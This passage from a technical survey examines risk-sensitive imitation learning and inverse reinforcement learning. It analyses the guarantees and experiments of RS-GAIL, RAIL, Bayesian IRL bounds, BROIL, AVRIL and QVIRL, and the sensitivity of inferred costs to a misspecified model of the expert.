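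For a given f, the learner's mix exceeds the expert's by 1 + λ times

max over d in D(π) of Σ d f − max over d′ in D(E) of Σ d′ f.

Subtracting a maximum is the same as adding a minimum of the negative, so this equals the maximum over d of the minimum over d′ of Σ (d − d′) f. As in the ordinary game, a convex penalty ψ(f) keeps the cost from overfitting the demonstrations. For a fixed d, the expression is linear in d′ and concave in f, and a minimax theorem lets the cost player move after d′ has been chosen. The best that player can then do is the convex conjugate of ψ, which gives

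loss(π) = max over d in D(π) of min over d′ in D(E) of ψ*((1 + λ)(d − d′)).

### A one-sided comparison

Lacotte and colleagues describe this as matching two sets, but the formula is less strict. It compares each distorted measure of the learner with the closest one of the expert's. If ψ* is a distance, the loss is zero whenever the learner's set lies inside the expert's, even if the expert's set is larger. The highest average cost over the learner's set then can't exceed the highest over the expert's. So for every cost in the class, the learner's average plus λ times its CVaR is no higher than the expert's, and the learner isn't penalized for having a thinner tail.

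The two-step coin task shows that the loss depends on which policy is the expert's. Suppose the cost depends only on the action, a or b, with α = 0.25 and λ = 1. The expert flips a coin to choose the first action and then takes the other, so every run uses each action once and the expert's set contains only the point (1, 1). A learner that flips a new coin at each step also averages (1, 1), so GAIL does not distinguish the two policies. But the learner's set also includes (1.5, 0.5), which comes from putting extra weight on the runs that use a twice. If costs can range from −1 to 1, the learner's loss is 2. If the two policies swap roles, the loss is 0, because the new learner's only point, (1, 1), lies inside the new expert's set.

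A zero loss bounds the mix and not, by itself, the CVaR, because a lower average can pay for a worse tail. Rearranging the bound gives

CVaR(C_L) − CVaR(C_E) ≤ (E[C_E] − E[C_L]) / λ.

Suppose the class contains only the true lorry costs, α is 0.05 and λ is 0.01. The overtaking learner's mix is 0.90 and the expert's is 1.01, so the learner passes the test, even though its CVaR is 15 and the expert's is 1. At λ = 0.05, a mean cost 0.25 below the expert's offsets at most 5 units of extra CVaR, and the overtaking learner fails because it has 14. If training stops with a loss of ε instead of zero, the right-hand side grows by ε/λ, so a small λ also magnifies the remaining error.

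To limit CVaR itself, the learner can also match the expert's ordinary occupancy measure, which makes their average costs equal under every cost function. The right-hand side is then zero, and a zero loss at any positive λ implies that the learner's CVaR is no higher than the expert's.

### The algorithm and where it departs from the guarantee

RS-GAIL trains a policy network and a cost network. In each round it samples runs from the current policy, adds up their costs under the current cost network, and marks the most costly fraction α as the tail. It does the same with the expert's recorded runs. It then updates the cost network with a gradient step that raises the cost of the learner's runs relative to the expert's, counting each run in a tail 1 + λ/α times as much as a run outside it. Next, it takes a small step on the policy to reduce the learner's mix of average cost and tail risk under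 the new cost network. The expert's tail doesn't appear in the policy step, since changing the policy can't affect it, so it limits the learner only through the cost network.

The Jensen–Shannon version uses a classifier, as GAIL does. Its published formula omits a constant of −log 4 that appears in the proof, but this doesn't change which policy is best. The Wasserstein version allows only cost functions whose values at any two state-action pairs differ by no more than the distance between the pairs.

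In theory, λ can be any non-negative number, and letting it grow without bound enforces the CVaR limit. In practice, Lacotte and colleagues try a finite grid of values, so each trained policy has at best a guarantee about one mix. Finding a policy on the grid that meets the limit would require checking its CVaR under the true cost, which the learner doesn't know.

The penalty ψ can weaken the guarantee, because the excess of the learner's mix under a cost f can be as large as the loss plus ψ(f). In the Wasserstein version, ψ is zero for every cost in the class, so the guarantee is not weakened. In the Jensen–Shannon version, ψ is positive, and it is large for costs that assign high values to the expert's own actions.

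In the Wasserstein version, it is difficult to keep the cost network inside the allowed class. Lacotte and colleagues do this by clipping every weight to between −0.05 and 0.05. A small clipped network can represent only some of the allowed cost functions, so the learner's risk is not limited under the others.

A gradient search over costs can also settle on a local optimum and miss a cost under which the learner does much worse. The cost player's problem is concave in the ordinary game, at least without neural networks, but not here, because the learner's CVaR is convex in the cost. In the coin task, the learner's bad tail shows up under a cost of 1 for a and −1 for b, and also under the reverse, but not under their average, which is zero everywhere. The policy step has a similar problem because, as the two routes showed, mixing two policies can give a higher CVaR than the weighted average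 of their CVaRs.

Finally, tails contain few runs. Out of 100 recorded runs, the tail contains 30 at level 0.3, 5 at level 0.05, and one at level 0.01. Suppose an expert crashes in 1% of runs, at a cost of 100, and all other runs cost nothing. The expert's true CVaR at level 0.05 is 20. But there is a 37% chance that the 100 runs contain no crash, which makes the estimate 0 and the limit too strict. There is a 26% chance that they contain two or more, which makes the estimate at least 40 and lets the learner crash at least twice as often as the expert.

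### RAIL: a thinner tail without the expert's

Santara, Naik and colleagues (2017) proposed an earlier, simpler method in *RAIL*, called risk-averse imitation learning. They add the learner's CVaR, multiplied by a constant, to the GAIL objective. They deliberately leave out the expert's CVaR because they want a low tail risk whatever the expert's attitude to risk.

Lacotte and colleagues point out that RAIL in effect compares the learner's whole set of distorted measures with a single point, the expert's ordinary occupancy measure. (Their version of the formula also gives the expert's term more weight than the original does.) A zero loss would be a stronger guarantee than RS-GAIL's, because the learner's CVaR would be no higher than the expert's average. But a learner in a random environment can rarely reach zero loss. Even a perfect copy of an expert who flips a new coin at each step has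 a positive loss. So RAIL pushes the learner to be more cautious, by an amount that depends on the constant, but its objective doesn't indicate when the learner's tail is as good as the expert's.

In 2017 Santara and colleagues tested RAIL on five simulated robots. The table gives the CVaR over the worst tenth of runs, which they write as level 0.9.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL |
|---|---|---|---|
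| Reacher | 6.3 | 13.3 | 9.4 |
| Hopper | −2,675 | −1,348 | −3,728 |
| HalfCheetah | −3,357 | −2,221 | −2,946 |
| Walker | −2,311 | −3,359 | −3,940 |
| Humanoid | −4,591 | −1,299 | −4,640 |

RAIL had lower tail risk than GAIL on all five tasks and lower tail risk than the expert on three. However, each figure comes from 50 runs, so each CVaR averages only about the five worst. On Walker, the expert's VaR was −5,403 and its CVaR was −2,311, so a few bad runs determined the comparison. GAIL, which does nothing to limit tail risk, also had lower tail risk than the expert on that task.

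Lacotte and colleagues used the same GAIL code but did not see GAIL perform as badly as it had in the 2017 runs. They found this unsurprising because these simulators are deterministic and the only randomness comes from the policy. On Hopper, GAIL's VaR in the 2017 runs was less than half as good as the expert's, so its poor performance was not confined to a few extreme runs. If GAIL was poorly trained in those runs, part of RAIL's advantage may be unrelated to risk.

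Lacotte and colleagues also object to one of RAIL's published gradients, and they seem to be right. The derivative of a run's total cost should combine a separate derivative for each state-action pair in the run, but the published formula replaces these with a single number. The mistake is in an appendix and may not have been in the code, but they corrected it in their own version of RAIL before comparing the two methods.

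### How RS-GAIL performed

The 2018 experiments used two classic control tasks and two simulated robots. In CartPole, the learner balances a pole on a cart, and one of its two possible pushes had a random strength a fifth of the time. In Pendulum, the motor was sometimes stronger than intended. The experts for these two tasks were trained to keep CVaR low, and the weight λ was 0.5. All methods received 100 expert runs, compared with the 1 to 20 that Ho and Ermon had used for GAIL, because learning about a tail takes more data. RAIL and the Jensen–Shannon version of RS-GAIL both started from a policy that GAIL had trained for 100 rounds.

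After training, Lacotte and colleagues ran each method for another 100 rounds, scored the policy from every round on 300 runs, and averaged the scores. They repeated this with 10 random seeds. The table gives the CVaR at level 0.3, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Task | Expert | GAIL | RAIL | RS-GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | −294 | −109 ± 36 | −163 ± 19 | −208 ± 17 |
| Pendulum | 401 | 1,495 ± 46 | 1,527 ± 56 | 1,419 ± 58 |
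| Hopper | −5,590 | −4,913 ± 231 | −5,141 ± 215 | −5,202 ± 222 |
| Walker | −6,440 | −5,341 ± 352 | −6,012 ± 215 | −6,111 ± 202 |

RS-GAIL had the lowest CVaR of the three methods on all four tasks, but the difference from RAIL is clear only on CartPole. Its CVaR was still higher than the expert's on every task, so it missed the limit. On Pendulum, no method came near the expert, whose average cost was 162 against RS-GAIL's 908. The mix, which the loss controls, was also worse than the expert's on every task. These results support RS-GAIL for improving on GAIL's tail risk, but they don't show the expert's tail risk working as a limit.

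The two robot tasks are also a weak test of risk. Their simulators are deterministic, so Lacotte and colleagues multiplied the costs by random noise and made the noise stronger in regions the expert rarely visited, which makes the expert look cautious by construction. Because an imitation learner never sees the costs, the noise affected only the finished policies' scores. The weight on tail risk was also just 0.05 on these tasks. At level 0.3, a run in the tail then counts only 17% more than any other run, so RS-GAIL trained on nearly the risk-neutral objective.

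RS-GAIL does much better in a second set of tables, which averages only the 10 best of the last 100 policies. Its CVaR improves to −278 on CartPole and 1,175 on Pendulum, and matches the expert's on Hopper and Walker. But choosing those policies requires the true cost, which a real learner lacks. The 10 best are also chosen separately for each measure, so the policies with the best averages may not be the ones with the best CVaRs. Picking the best of many noisy scores also inflates the results.

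Lacotte and colleagues report results for the Wasserstein version of RS-GAIL only on CartPole. Its CVaR was −59, compared with −30 for a Wasserstein version of GAIL and −208 for the Jensen–Shannon version of RS-GAIL. They suspect that clipping the weights caused the poor result, because it leaves a small network with very little flexibility.

### Inferring the expert's own attitude to risk

RS-GAIL's user has to choose α and λ, but the expert may not have cared about CVaR at that level, or at all. Singh, Lacotte and colleagues (2017), in *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Semi- and Non-Parametric Methods*, instead infer the expert's risk measure from the demonstrations. They assume that the measure is coherent, meaning it satisfies four conditions. A plan that costs more in every outcome can't count as less risky, adding a fixed cost adds the same amount of risk, doubling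 all costs doubles the risk, and the risk of two costs combined is never more than the sum of their separate risks.

Every coherent risk measure is the worst-case average cost over some set of probability distributions, which Singh and colleagues call the risk envelope. CVaR is the special case where no outcome's probability can rise by more than a factor of 1/α. The envelope contains only the true distribution if the expert is risk-neutral, and every distribution if the expert considers only the worst case. The method learns the expert's attitude to risk by narrowing down this set.

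Suppose a driver chooses a gap u, between 0 and 10, behind a car that may brake. The cost is (10 − u)² if it brakes and u² if it doesn't. A driver who gave braking a probability of q would choose u = 10q. If the true probability is 0.3 but the driver keeps a gap of 4, the highest probability in the driver's envelope must be 0.4. The learner can't infer the lowest from this choice, so it keeps every probability from 0 to 0.4.

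In general, each demonstration gives a linear program that rules out distributions the expert can't have considered. The remaining set always contains the true envelope. For a single decision with a known cost, Singh and colleagues prove that the learner's predictions eventually match the expert's actions exactly if the cost is strictly convex in the action and the demonstrations cover the relevant states densely.

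An envelope that is too large makes the learner overestimate both the risk of its own plans and the expert's risk. A learner that is no riskier than the expert under the enlarged envelope may still be riskier under the true one, so the outer bound alone doesn't provide a guarantee.

If the cost is also unknown, the demonstrations constrain only products of probabilities and cost weights. Singh and colleagues treat each product as a separate variable. This keeps the problem linear but drops the requirement that all the products come from one set of probabilities and one set of weights, so the method may not correctly separate the cost from the attitude to risk. Longer tasks are even harder because the expert also plans for events that never happen, and those plans don't appear in the demonstrations. For these tasks, Singh and colleagues use a maximum-likelihood method, which has neither the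 outer bound nor the proof of convergence.

Ten people drove in a simulator to test the maximum-likelihood method. Each person followed a car that randomly sped up, slowed down, changed lanes or carried on every 1.5 seconds. One minute of driving was used for training and another for testing. The method's error in predicting the distance between the cars was 3% to 22% lower than a risk-neutral model's, with the largest gains for the most cautious drivers. One of these drivers acted as if the car in front had a probability between 0.5 and 0.85 of slowing down, when the true figure was 0.3.

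Another driver's inferred envelope gave slowing down a very low probability. A learner that adopts such an envelope will repeat the driver's misjudgement and underestimate the danger of a collision. A CVaR limit computed with the true probabilities avoids this problem. The experiment also measured only how well a driver's next action could be predicted, not whether a learner would drive no more dangerously than the expert.

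A minute of driving can leave the envelope very loose. In *Active Learning for Risk-Sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019) note that one driver's envelope in earlier work still covered almost every possible distribution, because many demonstrations repeated what the learner already knew. They made the estimates converge faster by letting the robot choose disturbances that would draw more informative responses from the expert.

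Ratliff and Mazumdar (2017), in *Inverse Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, need far less information because they fix the form of the expert's preferences in advance and use gradient descent to fit only a few numbers. The form comes from prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, so it can describe an expert who avoids risk when gaining and seeks it when losing. Singh and colleagues object that the right form is hard to know beforehand.

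### Work since 2025

Lazzati and Metelli, in their work on return distribution matching, criticise both RS-GAIL and RAIL for using only a small part of the information about the expert's attitude to risk. The average and the CVaR at one level don't determine most of the distribution of total cost. A learner can meet a CVaR limit at level 0.3 and still have far worse runs than the expert in the most extreme 1%. Suppose the expert's cost is always 10, while the learner's is 100 in 1% of runs and 5 in the rest. The learner's average is 5.95 and its CVaR at level 0.3 is about 8.2, both below the expert's 10, but its CVaR at level 0.01 is 100. Matching the whole distribution would prevent this, but only their algorithms for a known cost are practical, and their experiments don't include RS-GAIL.

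Wu and colleagues handle an unknown reward, but their policy step is closer to RAIL's. They start from the difference between the learner's risk and the expert's, then drop the expert's risk because it doesn't depend on the learner's policy. RS-GAIL's policy step does the same, but its cost step still compares the learner's CVaR with the expert's. Wu and colleagues' reward step instead uses stochastic dominance, in the direction that doesn't limit the learner's tail risk.

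Their experiments are more realistic than RS-GAIL's in one respect, because the experts were trained on the random penalties that made the tasks risky. A simulated HalfCheetah had a one-in-ten chance of a large penalty at each step where it ran too fast. With ten demonstrations and no practice in the environment, the learned policies came within about 2% of the expert's score on HalfCheetah and Hopper and slightly beat it on Walker. Behavioural cloning reached 80%, 39% and 89% of the expert's score on the same three tasks, in that order. The scores don't include a separate figure for the tail, although the learner's distribution of returns was also close to the expert's on HalfCheetah.

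The user still has to choose the risk measure. Wu and colleagues found that the exact choice mattered little as long as it was not too far from the expert's own preference, but the user may not know that preference. They leave learning it from the demonstrations to future work.

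## What can be guaranteed from a probability distribution over possible costs?

A worst-case guarantee must hold for every candidate cost function, however unlikely. Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning assigns each candidate a probability, so the learner can give little weight to those that the demonstrations make very unlikely. The guarantee then holds only with some probability, and its reliability depends on how accurate the assigned probabilities are.

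### Updating on what the expert does

The learner starts with a prior, which gives the probability of each candidate cost before any demonstrations. It also needs a model of how the expert acts under each candidate c. The usual choice is the noisy expert from the first section, who picks action a in state s with probability

P(a | s, c) = exp(−βQ_c(s, a)) / Σ_b exp(−βQ_c(s, b)),

where Q_c is the average cost of taking an action and acting optimally from then on. The posterior probability of c is proportional to its prior probability times the product of P(a | s, c) over all recorded state-action pairs. The road's own probabilities are the same under every candidate, so they cancel.

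Suppose following the lorry costs 1, and the learner assigns equal probability to a scrape costing 15 or 40. With β = 1, the model predicts that the driver will follow on 44% of trips if a scrape costs 15, and on 73% if it costs 40. Each trip on which the driver follows therefore multiplies the odds in favour of 40 by 1.67. After five such trips, the probability that a scrape costs 40 has risen from 0.5 to 0.93.

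When there are infinitely many candidate costs, the learner samples from the posterior. Brown and Niekum use a version of Ramachandran and Amir's 2007 sampler. It makes a small random change to the cost weights, finds the best policy for the new weights, and computes how probable the demonstrations are under them. It then accepts or rejects the change by a rule that ensures the sampler visits each region of costs in proportion to that region's posterior probability. The method works even when the demonstrations are scattered state-action pairs from incomplete runs, but it must solve a planning problem for every proposed change.

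### Bad luck and wrong costs

A policy can turn out badly because a run goes wrong or because the learner was wrong about the cost. CVaR can measure either risk or both together. In the posterior from the first section, for example, a scrape costs 15 with probability 0.9 and 40 with probability 0.1.

| CVaR at level 0.05, taken over | Always follow | Always overtake |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate costs, averaging over runs | 1 | 2 |
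| Runs, if a scrape is known to cost 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Both | 1 | 17.5 |

In the first row, the worst 5% of the posterior consists of candidates in which a scrape costs 40 and overtaking costs 2 on average. In the last row, the worst 5% consists of all the runs with a scrape, whichever candidate is true. More demonstrations can reduce the uncertainty about the cost, but they don't change the chance of a scrape.

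The CVaR limits in the previous section concern bad runs, while the methods in this section mostly average over runs and measure tail risk across the candidate costs.

### A bound from a sorted list

Brown and Niekum's method takes any policy and estimates how far it could fall short of the best one:

1. Sample N costs from the posterior.
2. Under each sampled cost, subtract the best policy's average cost from the learner's. The difference is the learner's shortfall.
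3. Sort the N shortfalls from smallest to largest.
4. Return the k-th, where k = ⌈Nq + z√(Nq(1 − q)) − ½⌉.

Here q is the chosen quantile of the shortfall, z is 1.645 for 95% confidence, and the half-brackets mean rounding up. The 0.95 quantile is the VaR at level 0.05 in the convention used so far. With 1,000 samples and q = 0.95, the formula gives 950 + 11.3 − 0.5 = 960.8, which rounds up to 961, so the bound is the 961st smallest shortfall.

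If 1,000 sampled shortfalls are sorted from smallest to largest, the 950th is below the true 0.95 quantile about half the time. Each sample falls below that quantile with probability 0.95, so the number that do has a mean of 950 and a standard deviation of 6.9. Going about 11 places (1.6 standard deviations) further up the list reduces the chance of an underestimate to 5%. A bound with this 5% limit needs at least 59 samples at q = 0.95 and 299 at q = 0.99, because with fewer, even the largest sampled shortfall has more than a 5% chance of being too low.

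This calculation treats the samples as independent, but successive samples from the chain resemble each other. If ten chain samples carried only as much information as one independent sample, the right position in the list would be about the 986th.

A bound on the learner's shortfall against the best policy also bounds its excess cost over the expert, because the expert's policy never has a lower cost than the best one. If the shortfall is below 0.3 for 95% of the posterior, the excess over the expert is also below 0.3 for that 95%.

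The comparison can be loose, though, because the bound includes the expert's own shortfall. With the lorry posterior above, a learner that always follows copies the expert exactly, but it has a shortfall of 0.25 if a scrape costs 15 and none if it costs 40, so its VaR at quantile 0.95 is 0.25. Always overtaking has a VaR of 1 at that quantile. At quantile 0.9, always overtaking has the lower VaR, 0, because it is the best policy for exactly 90% of the posterior.

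### How tight the bound was in tests

Brown and Niekum tested the bound on 200 random 9 × 9 grids with eight types of terrain, using policies learned by Abbeel and Ng's method. The bound at quantile 0.95 averaged 0.94 with one demonstration, 0.25 with five, and 0.13 with nine. The bound was at least as large as the true shortfall in 98% of cases.

Syed and Schapire's formula for the number of demonstrations, when solved for the error, gives a bound on the shortfall of 143 after one demonstration and 48 after nine. Both bounds are useless, because no policy on these grids can be more than 10 worse than the best. Lowering the bound to 0.94 takes 23,146 demonstrations. However, the formula holds for every possible cost and environment, while the Bayesian bound relies on a prior and a model of the expert. Both were nearly correct by design in these tests, because Brown and Niekum drew the true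 weights at random, much as their uniform prior assumes, and the expert acted optimally.

A more realistic test used a driving simulator. The learner saw one demonstration of 100 steps, in which a car changed lanes at random but never hit anything or left the road. The task was to rank three ready-made policies. The worst-case feature bound, from the section on average cost, puts all the weight on the feature that differs most.

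| Policy | Collisions | Worst-case feature bound | Bound at quantile 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoids cars, prefers the right lane | 0 | 5.51 | 0.85 |
| Stays on the road, ignores other cars | 13.65 | 1.93 | 1.09 |
| Stays on the road, tries to hit cars | 42.75 | 4.11 | 2.44 |

The feature bound ranks the only safe policy last, because that policy spends far more time in the right lane than the demonstrator did. The Bayesian bound ranks the policies correctly because it accounts for what the demonstrator did when another car was in the way, which makes a strong dislike of the right lane an unlikely explanation for the demonstrator's behavior. But the bounds for the safe policy and for the one with more than 13 collisions are only 0.24 apart, so a user who accepted any policy with a bound below 1.1 would accept both.

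Brown and Niekum suggest that a robot could keep requesting demonstrations until its bound is low enough. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025) develops a way to choose those demonstrations. The expert starts from the state expected to reveal the most about where other actions would be better than the learner's policy. The aim is a policy that is approximately correct with probability at least 1 − δ, where the probability again comes from the posterior.

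### BROIL: choosing a policy by its tail over costs

A bound on a finished policy doesn't tell the learner how to find a better one. Brown and Niekum tried changing one action at a time to lower the VaR, which worked on a tiny grid, but finding the policy with the lowest VaR is NP-hard in general. CVaR is much easier to minimise. Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020), in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*, introduced BROIL, which picks the policy π that minimises

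κ · mean of ψ(π, c) + (1 − κ) · CVaR of ψ(π, c).

Both the mean and the CVaR are taken over the posterior, and the user sets κ between 0 (only the tail counts) and 1 (only the mean counts). ψ can be either the learner's average cost under c or that cost minus the expert's, a difference that Brown and colleagues call baseline regret.

With N sampled costs, CVaR at level α is the minimum over a number σ of

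σ + (1/(αN)) Σᵢ max(0, ψ(π, cᵢ) − σ).

The average cost under each cᵢ is linear in the policy's occupancy measure, so the problem is a linear program, which a computer can solve exactly. The same method can't handle the tail of the cost distribution across runs, because the occupancy measure doesn't determine that tail. Brown and colleagues solved problems with thousands of states in a few hundred seconds on a laptop. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (2021) extends the objective to continuous states and unknown environments by replacing the linear program with gradient steps.

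The regret version can give a direct guarantee relative to the expert. The expert's own policy has zero regret under every cost, so at κ = 0 the best policy has a CVaR of at most zero. VaR never exceeds CVaR, so at level 0.05 the learner's average cost is no higher than the expert's with posterior probability at least 95%. When κ is above 0, a lower mean can outweigh a positive CVaR, so the guarantee no longer holds. The guarantee also assumes that the learner knows the expert's feature totals, which BROIL has to estimate from the recorded runs.

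Like Brown and Niekum's bound, this guarantee concerns averages over runs. If more demonstrations lowered the probability of 40 below 1%, overtaking would have negative regret even in the worst 5% of the posterior, and BROIL at κ = 0 would always overtake.

One of the 2020 experiments used no demonstrations, only a prior over the costs of replacing machine parts and of leaving them to age. The prior over the cost of leaving them to age had a low mean and a long tail. The policy never replaced parts at κ = 1, but at κ = 0 it always replaced them in the oldest machines and sometimes in younger ones.

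In another example, a single demonstration avoided red cells on a grid but did not show how bad they were. At κ = 0, the regret version avoided all red cells. The version based on average cost took a shortcut through one red cell, because the detour was longer and ordinary cells might also have high costs.

BROIL had a better mean and a better CVaR than two earlier methods on this grid. But Brown and colleagues computed both measures from the same posterior that BROIL used to optimise its policy, so the comparison can't reveal errors in the posterior. They state that BROIL "does not guarantee safety".

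### Learning the distribution and the policy together

Sampling becomes impractical when each planning problem takes hours of reinforcement learning. *Scalable Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Chan and van der Schaar, 2021) proposes AVRIL, which uses variational inference to fit a simple distribution to the posterior instead of sampling from it. One neural network outputs a mean and a variance for the reward in each situation. AVRIL learns this distribution and a policy in a single training run, from recorded data alone.

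A full variational method would need the Q-values for every reward the distribution allows. AVRIL uses one set of Q-values, from a second network that also serves as the policy. The training objective has three parts: the Q-values must make the expert's actions probable, the reward distribution must stay close to the prior, and the reward implied by the Q-values, Q(s, a) − γQ(s′, a′), must be probable under the reward distribution.

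On intensive-care records, AVRIL predicted doctors' decisions about ventilators and antibiotics more accurately than the methods it was compared with. That is little evidence that its uncertainty about the reward is accurate, since nobody knows the doctors' true reward. Chan and van der Schaar acknowledge that they have no guarantee of how close the approximation is to the true posterior.

Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026), in *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, measured how far it strays. They used 100 random 8 × 8 grids, small enough for them to sample the true posterior, with five short demonstrations on each. They also tested their own method, QVIRL, which fits a joint Gaussian distribution to the Q-values and derives the rewards from it. This takes much less computation than deriving Q-values from rewards, because it requires no planning. Returns are scaled so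 that, under the true reward, a random policy scores 0 and the best policy scores 100.

| Method | States with the true reward inside the 90% interval | Return under the true reward | Worst tenth of the posterior, policy trained for the mean | Worst tenth of the posterior, policy trained for CVaR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 89% | 75 | 60 | 62 |
| QVIRL | 90% | 71 | 49 | 50 |
| AVRIL | 52% | −22 | −86 | 14 |

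AVRIL's intervals should have contained the true reward in 90% of states but did so in only 52%, so a bound computed from its posterior would be badly overconfident. Bajgar and colleagues attribute this to AVRIL's use of a single set of Q-values, which ties the reward distribution to one policy and makes that distribution far too narrow.

QVIRL's intervals are right, but training it for CVaR hardly improved the tail of the policy's cost. Each interval covers one state, whereas the tail depends on how errors in many states combine. QVIRL also learned two Atari games from raw images, with scores close to those of a strong imitation method, but there is no sampled posterior for these games to check its uncertainty against.

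A good policy can be rejected even when the posterior is correct. The policy that is best under the true reward scored −4 in the worst tenth of the posterior samples, because it crosses states that the demonstrations never reached.

### Distributional inverse reinforcement learning

Wu and colleagues also fit a reward distribution and a policy together, but they change the rule that links the expert to the reward. In terms of cost, their central quantity is

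V = ∫ max(0, P(C_E > z) − P(C_L > z)) dz.

V measures how far the expert falls short of stochastic dominance over the learner, and is zero when the expert dominates. Wu and colleagues give rewards a likelihood proportional to exp(−V), add a penalty for departing from the prior, and fit the reward distribution by variational inference. They then update the policy to increase V.

Under the true lorry costs, the expert's cost is always 1 and the overtaking learner's is 0 or 15. V is 0.95, which comes entirely from the 95% of runs in which the learner does better. The learner's scrapes add nothing to V, which would be the same if each had a cost of 1,000, so a small V does not limit the learner's risk.

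The original policy step weights only the quantiles at which the learner is already ahead of the expert. Wu and colleagues call this intractable because those quantiles can't be observed in training, so they use a fixed risk measure instead, usually CVaR at level 0.05. For the overtaking learner, the original step weights only the best 95% of runs and CVaR weights only the worst 5%, so they have no runs in common. The replacement is better for safety, but it changes the objective. The theorem connecting the two objectives requires the comparison to hold for every risk measure of a broad type, while the algorithm uses only one.

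After K iterations, the average squared gradient of the reward objective is of order 1/√K, which gives the 1/ε² iterations mentioned earlier. The proof of this convergence rate assumes that rewards are bounded and change smoothly with the network's parameters, and that the algorithm solves the policy step exactly. It establishes convergence to a stationary point, which may not be the best reward distribution.

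The benchmark scores below are rewards, so higher is better. The tasks with random penalties are those from the previous section.

| Robot | Random penalties: learner | Random penalties: expert | No penalties: learner | No penalties: expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,469 | 3,540 | 7,779 | 12,175 |
| Hopper | 886 | 892 | 3,411 | 3,512 |
| Walker | 1,526 | 1,478 | 4,570 | 5,384 |

The method is less convincing without the penalties, although on HalfCheetah it reached 11,239 when it had the same extra data as a competing method. In a separate test with random rewards and a cautious expert, Wu and colleagues replaced the dominance term with a comparison of averages. The score fell to 0.22, on a scale where 0 is the worst variant and 1 is the full method, so the dominance term helps a learner imitate a cautious expert.

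The reward distribution in this method is hard to use as a posterior over costs. Wu and colleagues draw a new reward at every step, which suits rewards that vary randomly. Suppose a road surface costs either 1 or 3 per step, and the learner doesn't know which. Over 100 steps the total is either 100 or 300. If the learner draws the cost afresh at each step, the total is nearly always between 170 and 230, so the learner underestimates the risk of reaching 300. Wu and colleagues leave modelling the links between rewards in different situations to future work.

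### What the 95% does not cover

The 95% confidence in Brown and Niekum's bound accounts only for the error from using a finite number of posterior samples. A bound that holds with 95% posterior probability would be correct in 95% of problems if the true costs were drawn from the prior and experts followed the assumed model exactly.

A wrong prior may take a lot of data to correct. If the lorry learner assigns a prior probability of 0.001 to a scrape cost of 40, the five trips that moved the even prior to 0.93 raise that probability only to 0.013. If a cost has a prior probability of zero, its probability stays at zero whatever the data.

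A wrong model of the expert is worse, because more data can make the learner more certain of a wrong answer. The lorry driver in the first section follows to avoid a 5% chance of a scrape, although a scrape costs only 15. The noisy model doesn't account for such caution, so under it each trip is further evidence that a scrape costs 40. Starting from an even prior, the probability of that cost reaches 0.994 after ten trips. The bound on the shortfall of a learner that always follows is then zero at quantile 0.95, but its true shortfall is 0.25. The learner is still no worse than the expert here, because it copies the expert.

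That comparison can fail as well. Suppose a scrape costs 400, and the driver can see far enough ahead to overtake only when the road is clear, which is on half of all trips. The driver therefore never scrapes and has an average cost of 0.5. The learner can't see that far, and overtaking blindly leads to a scrape 5% of the time. The records show overtaking on half of the trips. Under the noisy model, that happens only if the two actions cost the same on average, so the posterior settles on a scrape cost of 20. Because all policies then look equally good, the learner's bound shrinks towards zero whichever policy it chooses. But if it always overtakes, its true average cost is 20.

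Brown and Niekum saw a milder failure in their own tests. When the expert took a random action a fifth of the time and β was set to 50, which assumes a nearly perfect expert, the bounds often fell below the true shortfall. Values of β above 1 and up to 10 worked well. The user has to choose β, and a small set of demonstrations gives little evidence for that choice.

### How sensitive is the inferred cost?

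No model of human behaviour is exact, so it matters whether a small error in the model can cause a large error in the inferred cost. Skalse and Abate (2024) show that it can in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They measure the distance between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that both rank all policies the same way. If the learner assumes the wrong discount factor or transition probabilities, the distance between the inferred and true rewards can reach about 0.5, however small the mistake.

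This happens because potential-shaping terms cancel only at the discount factor they were built for. If the learner uses 0.99 and the expert 0.98, a potential of 1,000 leaves a cost of 10 per step, and a larger potential leaves more. Bounding the class of costs limits this leftover cost, and Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the class may help, provided it still contains the true cost.

They also prove that an arbitrarily small change in the observed policy can reverse the inferred ranking. This happens when the true cost hardly distinguishes between policies, so two opposite costs produce almost the same behaviour. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know the expert's goals. It matters less for a bound on average cost in the same environment, because choosing the wrong policy adds little cost when the policies hardly differ in cost.

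*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that the noisy model preserves the ranking of policies when β is wrong, because a wrong β only rescales the cost, but not under any other error. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the expert's suboptimality, judged by the β that the learner assumes, grows with the square of the mismatch, so small mismatches have very little effect. The ranking result assumes that the learner knows the expert's policy exactly. With finite data, β also determines how quickly the learner rules out other costs, which is why Brown and Niekum's bounds still failed at β = 50.

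A more hopeful answer comes from Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. They too have a negative theorem. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, they construct an expert who is almost identical to the assumed model and yet leads the learner to a very wrong reward. But the construction alters the expert's behaviour at exactly the recorded actions, which they consider unlikely in practice. Their positive theorem is

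E‖θ̂ − θ‖² ≤ (2/m) · D,

where θ̂ and θ are the inferred and true reward parameters, and D is the average KL divergence between the expert's action probabilities and the model's. The constant m comes from an assumption called strong log-concavity, which says that the log-probability of each action curves downward by at least m as the parameters change. Under it, a better model always gives a better bound on the reward error.

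The bound can be very loose. Hong and colleagues give an explicit limit on D when the discount factor is wrong. With four actions, rewards of at most 1, and a discount factor of 0.90 mistaken for 0.89, the limit is 7.3. By comparison, a completely predictable choice among four actions and a uniformly random one are only 1.4 apart.

Their experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In simulated grids and a lunar-landing game, the reward error shrank steadily as the model approached the expert's true behaviour. They found the same pattern when they fitted a policy to the play of ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash. But in each case the learner had to infer only a single number, such as the position of the landing pad.

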